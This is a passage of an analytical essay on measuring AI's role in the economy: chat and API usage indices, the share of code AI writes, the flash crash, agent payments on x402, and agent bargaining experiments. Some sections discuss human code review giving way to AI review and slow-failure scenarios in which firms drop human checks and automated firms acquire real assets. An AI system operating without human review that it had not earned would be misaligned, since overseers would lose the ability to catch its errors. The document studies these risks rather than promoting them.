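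The fall in API automation is harder to explain. PPC Land attributes it to how workflows are classified, which is plausible, but Anthropic does not offer this explanation. If augmentation rose only slightly while automation fell sharply, many more records must have fitted neither class. That could happen as agents produce more of the traffic, because the two classes were designed for chat and may suit agents badly. A single request from the middle of an agent's work, such as one that returns a test result, contains no person to collaborate with and no clear point at which someone hands over a task.

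### The same model in a different product

Scores on the autonomy scale depend substantially on the product around a model. According to Anthropic's June edition, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. They scored higher for 26 of the 31 types of output compared. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same type of output. For a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

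Model choice may explain part of this difference, since 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, then the most capable class in general use, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product is probably more important than the model. The comparison is not an experiment, however, and people who want to delegate may be more likely to choose Claude Code. In either case, the model's benchmark score would not reflect the difference, because it is the same in both products.

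Autonomy and automation can also move in opposite directions. In chat, average autonomy rose from 3.38 to 3.41 between November and February, while automation fell by a percentage point. Automation is much more common in the API than in chat, but autonomy is lower, which fits the well-specified office tasks that firms send through it, such as sorting emails into categories. The 77% automation figure therefore didn't measure the share of business decisions that Claude was making.

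OpenAI has found a similar division between chat and agents in its own records. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studies Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

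The shift looks larger when measured by tokens than by users. A commentary on the study, also called *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), reports that fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex in the four weeks to 11 June. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates, in individuals' combined use of Codex and ChatGPT. Its share was 63.3% for users in organisations and 99.8% for OpenAI's own staff. Counting tokens gives more weight to big jobs than counting conversations does, which seems right for measuring work. But an agent can also produce many tokens without making progress, and Virtualization Review (2026) points out that tokens are not the same as completed work. It adds that the study's strongest evidence concerns OpenAI's own workforce, which Johnston and colleagues themselves call atypical.

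### What other companies' chat records show

The largest study of ChatGPT, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covered consumer accounts. According to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*, it examined 1.58 million messages and found that 28.3% sought guidance, 28.1% involved writing and 21.3% sought information. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that over 70% of queries were unrelated to work and that few people used the chatbot for coding. In Claude's chat service, by contrast, 46% of conversations were for work in November 2025, and about a third matched computer and mathematical tasks. A researcher who inferred AI's strengths from usage would therefore rank programming first using Claude's records, but writing and advice first using ChatGPT's.

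At Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, a consumer chatbot. They separated the activity the user wants done from the activity the AI performs. If someone asks how to clear a jammed printer, the person is repairing and the AI is instructing. Users most often wanted help with gathering information and writing, while the AI mostly gave information, wrote, taught and advised. Anthropic's task matching doesn't make this distinction. Appel and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that a conversation can match a teacher's task of giving a lecture without showing whether the teacher will spend any less time lecturing.

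Anthropic and Microsoft both find more use for schoolwork in poorer countries and more personal use in richer ones. Writing and advice are popular across the rival chatbots, but there are large gaps in coding and in the share of use that is for work. The Context Window Podcast, which compared several of the usage reports, therefore overstates the similarity when it concludes that people use the chatbots in almost the same way and that the important difference is between chatbots and agents.

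OpenAI's later release, *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (October 2026), covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries and lets researchers follow them over time. The activities are much broader than O\*NET's tasks, so they are more likely to combine jobs as different as the casino cashier's and the online merchant's. Like the 2025 study, the release covers only consumers, so it leaves out the business traffic in which Anthropic found the most automation.

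Surveys conducted outside the companies cast doubt on these indices. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which tasks they use AI for, and found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) reports that the correlation between workers' answers and the logs from OpenAI and Microsoft was as low as 0.10. It also reports that the logs contained no use for directing an organisation's operations, which is part of the job for 43% of workers.

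People may misremember what they use AI for, but Anthropic's records show a gap similar to the survey's. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's own user survey, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for things other than managing. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) also describes workers who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. Usage records are therefore better evidence of what AI is doing than of whose work it is. If a marketing manager asks for a small program, for example, the index counts it as a programmer's task, and the transcript may not show who asked.

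### From usage to competence

All the percentages in the Economic Index are shares of Claude use. If people used Claude twice as much next year for the same mix of purposes, the percentages would stay the same, even though AI would be doing more of the economy's work. If many more people asked Claude for recipes, coding's share would fall, even if Claude wrote as much code as before. Like observed exposure, these percentages are not activity shares, because they leave out work that people do without Claude.

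The index doesn't even cover all of Claude. The API sample leaves out firms that reach it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and in August 2025 it came from customers who made up about half of direct API use. Anthropic does have one measure with an outside denominator, the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

AUI = (country's share of Claude use) / (country's share of working-age population)

Denmark's value of 2.1 means that Danes used Claude about twice as much as would be expected from Denmark's population. The formula corrects for population but not for whether Danes prefer Claude to ChatGPT. The survey by Bick and colleagues has the advantage of covering workers who don't use AI. It finds that workers use AI for many tasks, but in most of these tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do the task use AI for it.

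How often people use AI for a task is also a poor measure of how much the task matters. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions, but that the scientists surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to results. People may use AI most for the tasks that are easiest to hand over.

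The success measure comes closest to measuring competence, but it depends on Claude's assessment of its own work. The classifier uses only the transcript, which doesn't show whether a program crashed a week later or a client rejected a report. An API record also ends after one reply, so a job that Claude finished on the fifth attempt could look like four failures, which may be one reason the API's success rate is only 49%. Appel and colleagues report that they compared the classifier with human ratings and found that a simple version agreed with people better than a more elaborate one. They also argue that several noisy measures can be informative together. However, their published checks against outside data cover the estimates of time and education but not the success rate.

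Estimates of AI's effect on productivity depend heavily on that success rate. Anthropic had earlier estimated that widespread use of AI at the level of late 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. When Appel and colleagues multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points using chat data and 1.0 using API data. This method has the same circularity that Yin's team criticised in exposure scores, because Claude supplies both the time savings and the success rates used to discount them. Outside researchers are beginning to get some access to usage data. In an Anthropic pilot, three research groups designed their own studies of aggregate Claude data, but used the company's analysis tool.

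When Anthropic compared its usage records with tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on longer tasks in real use than in the tests. METR gives each model a fixed set of tasks and calculates its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the November 2025 sample, was about two hours. In Anthropic's records, the model had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 3.5 hours in the API and about 19 hours in chat, though Anthropic had to extrapolate from a fitted line to get the chat figure.

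Anthropic doesn't take this to mean that METR underestimated the model. People choose what to bring to Claude and tend to avoid tasks they expect it to fail. In chat, they can also break a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Appel and colleagues warn that a better model might not raise the success rates in their data, because people would respond by giving it harder work. The 19-hour figure describes a person and Claude working together on tasks the person selected. It reflects ordinary use, which METR's test does not, but it greatly overstates what Claude could have done alone on the same tasks.

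## How much of the world's code does AI write?

Usage indices leave out the work that people do without AI. Software is easier to measure because programmers keep records of nearly everything they write, with or without AI. They save changes in batches called commits, often on GitHub. A pull request (PR) proposes adding commits to the main version of a project, and colleagues can review it before somebody merges it. The team then packages the code as a release for users. Researchers can count AI's work at any of these stages and divide it by the total to get an activity share.

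Nobody has measured how much of all the world's code AI writes, and much of that code is private. Published figures range from under a fifth to nearly everything, mainly because people have counted different things in different places.

### Three ways of counting

Outsiders can't see a company's private code, so most figures about it come from the company itself. *The new CEO flex* (Goldman, 2025) collected some early figures. Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share of the company's code at 20% to 30%, and Salesforce's chief executive claimed that AI did up to half of all work in functions such as engineering and customer support. By January 2026, the head of Claude Code put the share of code across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). A more careful count for May 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was lower, at just over 80% of the lines merged into the company's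 codebase.

The newest company figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock-market listing. According to Amplifying (2026), a research site that tracks coding agents, the filing gives AI's share of Anthropic's internal code contributions in September 2026 as over 90%. This is better evidence than a remark in an interview because a company risks legal penalties for false statements in such a filing. But "contributions" could mean lines, commits or pull requests.

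Another method is to search public projects for the marks that many coding agents leave on their work. On 1 December 2026, Amplifying found a mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub. A month earlier, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reported a share of 21% of 1,805. These figures don't establish a fall, because the most recent pull requests are only those people submitted in a short window. The share also depends on the programming language. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, in July it was 37.6% for Swift, which programmers use for Apple apps, and 26.7% for TypeScript, which is common on the web.

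These counts are best read as a minimum. As Amplifying acknowledges, some agents work under the developer's own identity and leave no public trace. Teams can also remove the marks that other agents leave. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) applied several detection techniques to the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The techniques matched nothing in early 2024, before agents were in use, so false alarms seem rare. By the end of the period, they matched 17% of PRs. That share is no higher than the share for GitHub as a whole, even though people at these organisations probably use coding agents more than most programmers do, which suggests that a lot of AI's work goes undetected.

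A classifier can find AI-written code that isn't marked as such, including code pasted from a chatbot. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained one to recognise AI-written functions (short, named blocks of code) in the programming language Python. They ran it on 80 million commits by 200,000 developers from 2018 to 2024, and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions from US contributors by December 2024.

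Any estimate of this kind depends on the classifier's error rates. If s is the true AI share, h the fraction of AI functions that the classifier flags, and f the fraction of human functions that it flags by mistake, then

share flagged = s × h + (1 − s) × f

Suppose the classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions (h) and 5% of human-written ones (f). If it flags 30.5% of all functions, the true AI-written share is 30%. But if programmers have picked up stylistic habits from AI and f is really 10%, the same result implies a true share of about 26%. An old classifier may also miss code written by newer models. The estimate is two years old and predates Claude Code.

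| Method | Latest figure | Date | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Over 90% of code contributions | September 2026 | Anthropic's internal code |
| Agent marks | 17.8% of PRs | 1 December 2026 | 1,990 recent public PRs on GitHub |
| Classifier | 30.1% of Python functions | December 2024 | US contributors to open-source projects on GitHub |

### How Anthropic's 90% lost its qualification

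In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't restrict this to his own company, and he added that programmers would still have to specify the overall design. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* traces his later statements about the prediction. In September Amodei put the share at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". In October, on stage with Salesforce's Marc Benioff, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly.

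Press coverage soon dropped or changed the qualification. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) applied the figure to the whole company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* mentioned teams in the text, but changed "many" to "most". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had talked privately to Anthropic employees, thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that the company-wide share of merged lines was more like 50%. It thought the share would be nearer 90% if one counted all useful code, including single-use scripts.

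Anthropic has since explained in a footnote that its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only merged lines that it can trace to Claude. It considers the lower figure conservative, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that no human typed. The Decoder's article gave both numbers but put the 90% in the headline. If the September 2026 figure refers to merged code, Amodei's prediction came true at Anthropic about a year late. None of the evidence suggests that it has come true for code in general.

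### One project, five shares

Suppose a small team spends a month building a booking app with an AI agent. The agent drafts 18,000 lines and the programmers draft 2,000. The programmers discard three quarters of the agent's lines and a quarter of their own. Only 40 of the team's 100 commits carry the agent's mark, because the programmers submit the rest under their own names. The agent builds two of the released app's ten features from a short request, while people design and partly write the other eight.

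| What the team counts | AI's part | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines drafted | 18,000 | 20,000 | 90% |
| Lines kept | 4,500 | 6,000 | 75% |
| Commits with the agent's mark | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Released features that the agent built alone | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Released features that contain any AI code | 10 | 10 | 100% |

All five shares are correct, and a company could publish any of them as the share of its code that AI writes. The share can also rise while people write as much as before. If the agent adds 6,000 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share of the lines kept rises from 75% to 87.5%. Redwood Research makes a similar point about low-value code that is easy to produce, and guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even where AI wrote 90% of the code.

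Counts of code volume have the same weakness. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, Amplifying reports a company figure of over 45 times the 2024 average. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but it is hard to believe that an engineer's work became five times as valuable in three months.

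### A company that ordered a doubling of output

Researchers need more than AI's share of code to judge whether the extra code is valuable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests (PRs) within twelve months. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code.

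The early adopters had already been far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect of AI. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The basic model is

log(y_it) = α_i + β₁ × Adopted_it + β₂ × Post_t + ε_it

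Here y_it is the number of PRs that developer i wrote in month t, and α_i captures lasting differences between developers. Adopted equals 1 in months when the developer used AI, Post equals 1 after the June announcement, and ε_it is the variation the regression doesn't explain. β₁ is the effect of adoption. A stricter version replaces Post with a separate term for every calendar month, which removes the effects of anything that affected all developers at once, such as a holiday or a new AI model.

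Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Under the strict model, AI accounts for a factor of 1.46. Output changed little at the announcement and rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI. Most of the gain came later, as developers used the tools more. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to start and two other statistical methods gave much smaller estimates of the effect of adoption.

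Developers don't seem to have responded to the PR target by splitting their work into smaller PRs, because the median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Their output of new features and bug fixes also grew faster than their total number of PRs, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

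By April 2026 the company was labelling about 90% of its PRs as AI's work. The share of PRs that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled PR with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence that it held up, because a team reverts only the mistakes it notices, and He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

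Code review changed much more. The company had 3.1 times as many PRs as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of PRs that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on only 21% of PRs, down from 39%. The company's spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 a month, much faster than output.

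Open projects show less of a decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed about 80% of PRs without traces of AI, and that the rate for PRs with traces was typically eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific AI users may account for it.

### From code to releases

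In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work under a developer's supervision; and agents that finish a task alone. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which tool.

Developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Other things may have changed in that year, so they repeated the analysis for coding tools that don't use AI, to check that the method doesn't produce an effect by itself.

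The table shows how developers' output changed once they had adopted all three generations of tools.

| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| PRs | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing or testing. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

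[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

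However, they estimated σ from the shrinking gains, so their estimate isn't independent proof that human effort is the bottleneck. Counting releases can also understate progress, because a team that releases every two weeks may put more into each release without releasing more often.

Demirer and colleagues then looked for effects on users in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which. Total use could also stay flat even if the new apps were good, because people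 have limited time for apps.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies broadly agree where they overlap. Pull requests (PRs) per developer rose by a factor of 2.09 at the company and 2.5 on GitHub. He et al. did not measure releases, and most of the increase in PRs that Demirer et al. found did not carry through to releases. The company could therefore have doubled its PRs and still released only slightly more software.

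The company that He and colleagues studied may also have done better than that. Its managers dealt with the bottleneck in review by handing much of the reviewing to AI, which not every GitHub project can do. It also sells to businesses, and the app stores don't cover most business software. Some valuable work never leads to a new product. Anthropic reports, for example, that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes there that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Counts of releases and downloads would largely miss that kind of improvement. Data on customers and outages at companies like the one in the study would help settle how much of the extra output is useful.

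### What a share of code shows about competence

A high share of merged code shows that AI writes code that organisations will accept at a price they will pay. Whether it is also good evidence of quality depends on who reviews the code. At the company in He and colleagues' study, human review weakened as AI's share rose, and by the end almost a third of PRs had no human review. The flat rate of reverts is better evidence of aggregate competence than the 90% share, because it reflects the combined work of AI writers, AI reviewers and the remaining human reviewers. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website, which is useful but leaves most of them to other safeguards.

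Code is also an unusually favourable case for AI. An agent can run a program, see a test fail and correct the mistake before anyone reviews the code, and a team can usually undo a bad change. Lawyers and loan officers have no comparable test, and their mistakes may be much harder to reverse. Programmers took up AI early, and some of them build the models. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced use of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. A 90% share of one company's code does not imply that AI could do 90% of the work in most other occupations.

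The share of code that goes into use without human review may be more informative about slow-failure scenarios than the share that AI writes. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the stages that still need people limit output, and this limit disappears if AI can do those stages without human review. Firms therefore have a strong reason to remove the remaining human checks, and may do so before they have good evidence that AI can replace them.

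## How many transactions do AI systems carry out?

Trades and payments, like code, leave countable records. Software also did much of the work in financial markets long before AI agents existed, and many of the programs were very simple. These markets offer a precedent for an economy in which machines carry out most of an activity.

### Programs that trade

In algorithmic trading, a program decides when to place an order, at what price or in what size. In high-frequency trading (HFT), the fastest kind, firms buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to end the day with almost no holdings. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, noted that estimates of HFT's share of US stock trading varied widely but were typically half of total volume or more. The share for all algorithmic trading must have been higher, because mutual funds and pension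 funds also use programs to carry out their orders.

The estimates vary partly because public trading data don't show which orders came from an HFT firm. Researchers with access to account records look for accounts that trade very often while holding small positions, or they classify whole firms based on what they know about each firm's business. They also have to decide how to count trades, since each has a buyer and a seller. Suppose HFT firms are on both sides of 20 trades in every 100, on one side of 50, and on neither side of 30. Researchers could report HFT's share of trading as 70%, because HFT firms take part in 70 of the 100 trades, or as 45%, because they account for 90 of the 200 sides.

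A program needs very little general ability to do this work. It can offer to buy a share slightly below the current price and to sell it slightly above, thousands of times a day, with no information about what the company makes.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by roughly 1,000 points within the day. This was the largest one-day decline in the index's history up to then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their final findings are dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

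The investigators traced the worst of the fall to one very large order on a day when traders were nervous. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program was designed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

That rule makes sense if high volume means that many people want to buy. If the market trades 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. But if fast traders start passing the same contracts among themselves and volume doubles, the program sells 18,000, even though no additional buyers want to own them.

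Something close to this happened in the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which found that in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency trading firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Other traders had been buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Futures stopped falling after the exchange's systems halted trading for five seconds.

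In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was no single culprit. Account records support this, since HFT firms traded that afternoon much as they had on the three previous days. Each program followed its rules, and the failure came from how those rules interacted in a market with few willing buyers. Testing any one program in normal conditions would probably have found nothing wrong.

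The episode shows that a large share of activity does not imply high competence. Programs that could do almost nothing else carried out a large part of a market's trading, and the market's software as a whole turned out to be much less competent than its record on ordinary days suggested.

More capable software won't necessarily remove the problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that quirks that are harmless in individual AI agents may compound into failures of the whole system, even without errors shared by copies of one model. Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a defined request and result, but they do worse as lasting peers with separate goals, which is how they usually meet in a market.

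### How an agent pays

AI agents have begun to buy things as well as trade them. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on a study the company commissioned with the data firm Artemis, distinguishes two kinds of purchase. An agent may book a flight or manage a subscription for a person, usually paying by card. Or one program may pay another, often less than a dollar, for a single piece of data or a little computing time.

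Somebody has to authorise an AI agent to make payments. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, describes four of the new standards for these payments. Google's AP2 lets a merchant verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and the payment processor Stripe, lets people buy from merchants inside a conversation with an assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, and x402, from Coinbase and Cloudflare, both handle payments between machines.

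To make an x402 payment, an agent requests something from a website, and the site replies with a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and covers the ledger's fee. Nearly all the money moves as USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar.

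No person approves individual payments, so people can control them only through limits set beforehand. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that monitors financial risk and needs current prices. The agent requests a quote from a data provider, checks that the provider is on an approved list and that the fee is below the agent's spending cap, pays, and attaches the receipt to its report.

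Cards are poorly suited to such small purchases because of their fixed fees. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. At that rate, a merchant would pay slightly over 30 cents to collect one cent.

### What the payment counts contain

Most published statistics come from x402 because it is the only one of the four standards whose full volume is visible on public ledgers. The averages in the last column below are the total value divided by the number of transactions.

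| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, x402, without identified test and wash activity | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Visa, MPP, without identified test and wash activity | First weeks after mid-March 2026 | 115,000 | $25,000 | 22 cents |
| Hodge, x402, everything through known facilitators | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

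Visa says the average payment under both standards is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give a higher average. The typical payment may well be that small, with a few large ones raising the average.

Calculating an activity share also requires a total. The Federal Reserve counted roughly 200 billion card, bank-transfer and cheque payments in the United States in 2021, worth about $128 trillion. Even if American AI agents had made every x402 payment since launch, those payments would equal about 0.1% of the 2021 total by number and less than a millionth by value.

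Most x402 payments probably did not come from agents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the number of payments can't be used to measure adoption, because anyone who wants a high number can produce one almost for free. The facilitator covers the fee, and the ledger doesn't show who controls the accounts at either end. A person with two accounts can pass the same cent back and forth all day, a practice known as wash trading.

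Artemis has tried to filter out gamed payments. According to the crypto research firm Four Pillars, Artemis's method classed an average of 64% of x402 payments as gamed between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps the details secret so that people can't evade the filter. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the method.

Estimates of value have been unreliable too. *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* compares three figures for the same thirty days: $24 million as reported, $3 million on the ledger, and $1.6 million after Artemis removed wash trades. MEXC's *a16z and Artemis question hype around AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Bloomberg featured data from x402's own website, and that Noah Levine of the investment firm a16z crypto then showed that the data appeared to be inaccurate.

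The counts have also changed in ways that AI's abilities can't explain. BeInCrypto, a news site, reports Artemis figures showing that payments fell 92%, from about 731,000 a day in December 2025 to 57,000 a day in February 2026. Hodge found that much of the identifiable activity in late 2025 was speculation, a lot of it consistent with people creating joke cryptocurrencies.

Hodge made the most careful attempt to isolate the agents. He first removed accounts that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This left $25.6 million, about half the total value. He then applied two tests for whether the payer was an agent, since an ordinary scheduled program leaves exactly the same record as an agent.

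The looser test accepted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Of the remaining value, 7.5% passed the looser test and 0.6% passed the stricter one, or roughly $1.9 million and $150,000 since May 2025.

Hodge admits that the tests may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price. A program without AI could also pass the looser test if the prices it paid varied. The range is therefore only a rough guide, but the true figure would have to be many times higher to matter to the wider economy.

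Future counts could instead be too low. *Bajillion* (2026) proposes to process very small payments off the blockchain and record only their net effect on it at intervals. If two agents paid each other a million times in an hour and one ended up owing the other a dollar, the blockchain would show only the one-dollar difference.

These figures exclude what agents buy with cards, which could easily be worth more. Ten thousand flights at $500 each would cost $5 million, more than twice Hodge's upper estimate for x402. A flight booked by an agent can look much like any other online purchase in a card network's data.

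### Agents that bargain for people

Payment records show that an agent bought something, but not whether it was the right thing at a good price. Anthropic has run two small markets to find out.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then represented each employee on an open trading floor, where it pitched their book and bargained with other employees' agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with something they would enjoy.

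Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared their rankings with their agents' guesses. The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27, in the same order as their owners. Random guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic fairly calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents still got nearly four in ten comparisons wrong, so they are not yet good judges of their owners' taste.

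The agents traded well with the information they had. The market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. This is an old problem in market design. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) traces it from floor trading to AI agents, asking whether a market can allocate goods well without its participants revealing everything they know and want. The paper argues that new technology changes the cost of the problem but does not eliminate it.

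Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected the agents' negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), shows who gains from a better model. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but the employees exchanged goods from only one run. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

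Stronger models got better deals. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

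The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, mostly did not notice the disadvantage. Participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

These were colleagues trading spare belongings in a friendly setting, and firms with money at stake may behave very differently. Still, the result casts doubt on one of the protections that Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on, the ability of consumers to discipline the economy through what they buy. A customer who can't tell a good agent from a poor one has little reason to switch. Counting transactions would not reveal the difference either, because the $38 bike and the $65 bike each count as one sale.

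### Share by count and share by value

Suppose that in one day AI agents make a million payments of one cent each, and a person pays one invoice for $10 million. The agents made 99.9999% of the payments but spent only $10,000, about 0.1% of the money. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI now makes almost all payments, even though a person spent nearly all the money.

The contrast could become much more extreme. *Bajillion* aims for hundreds of millions of payments per second, each as small as a millionth of a dollar. At 100 million per second, agents would make 8.64 trillion payments a day. If each were a millionth of a dollar, they would total $8.64 million, less than the single invoice.

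The share by value matters more for slow failure. The automated firms in Critch's story become dangerous by trading in materials, property and utilities, and they could not acquire much of these through one-cent data queries.

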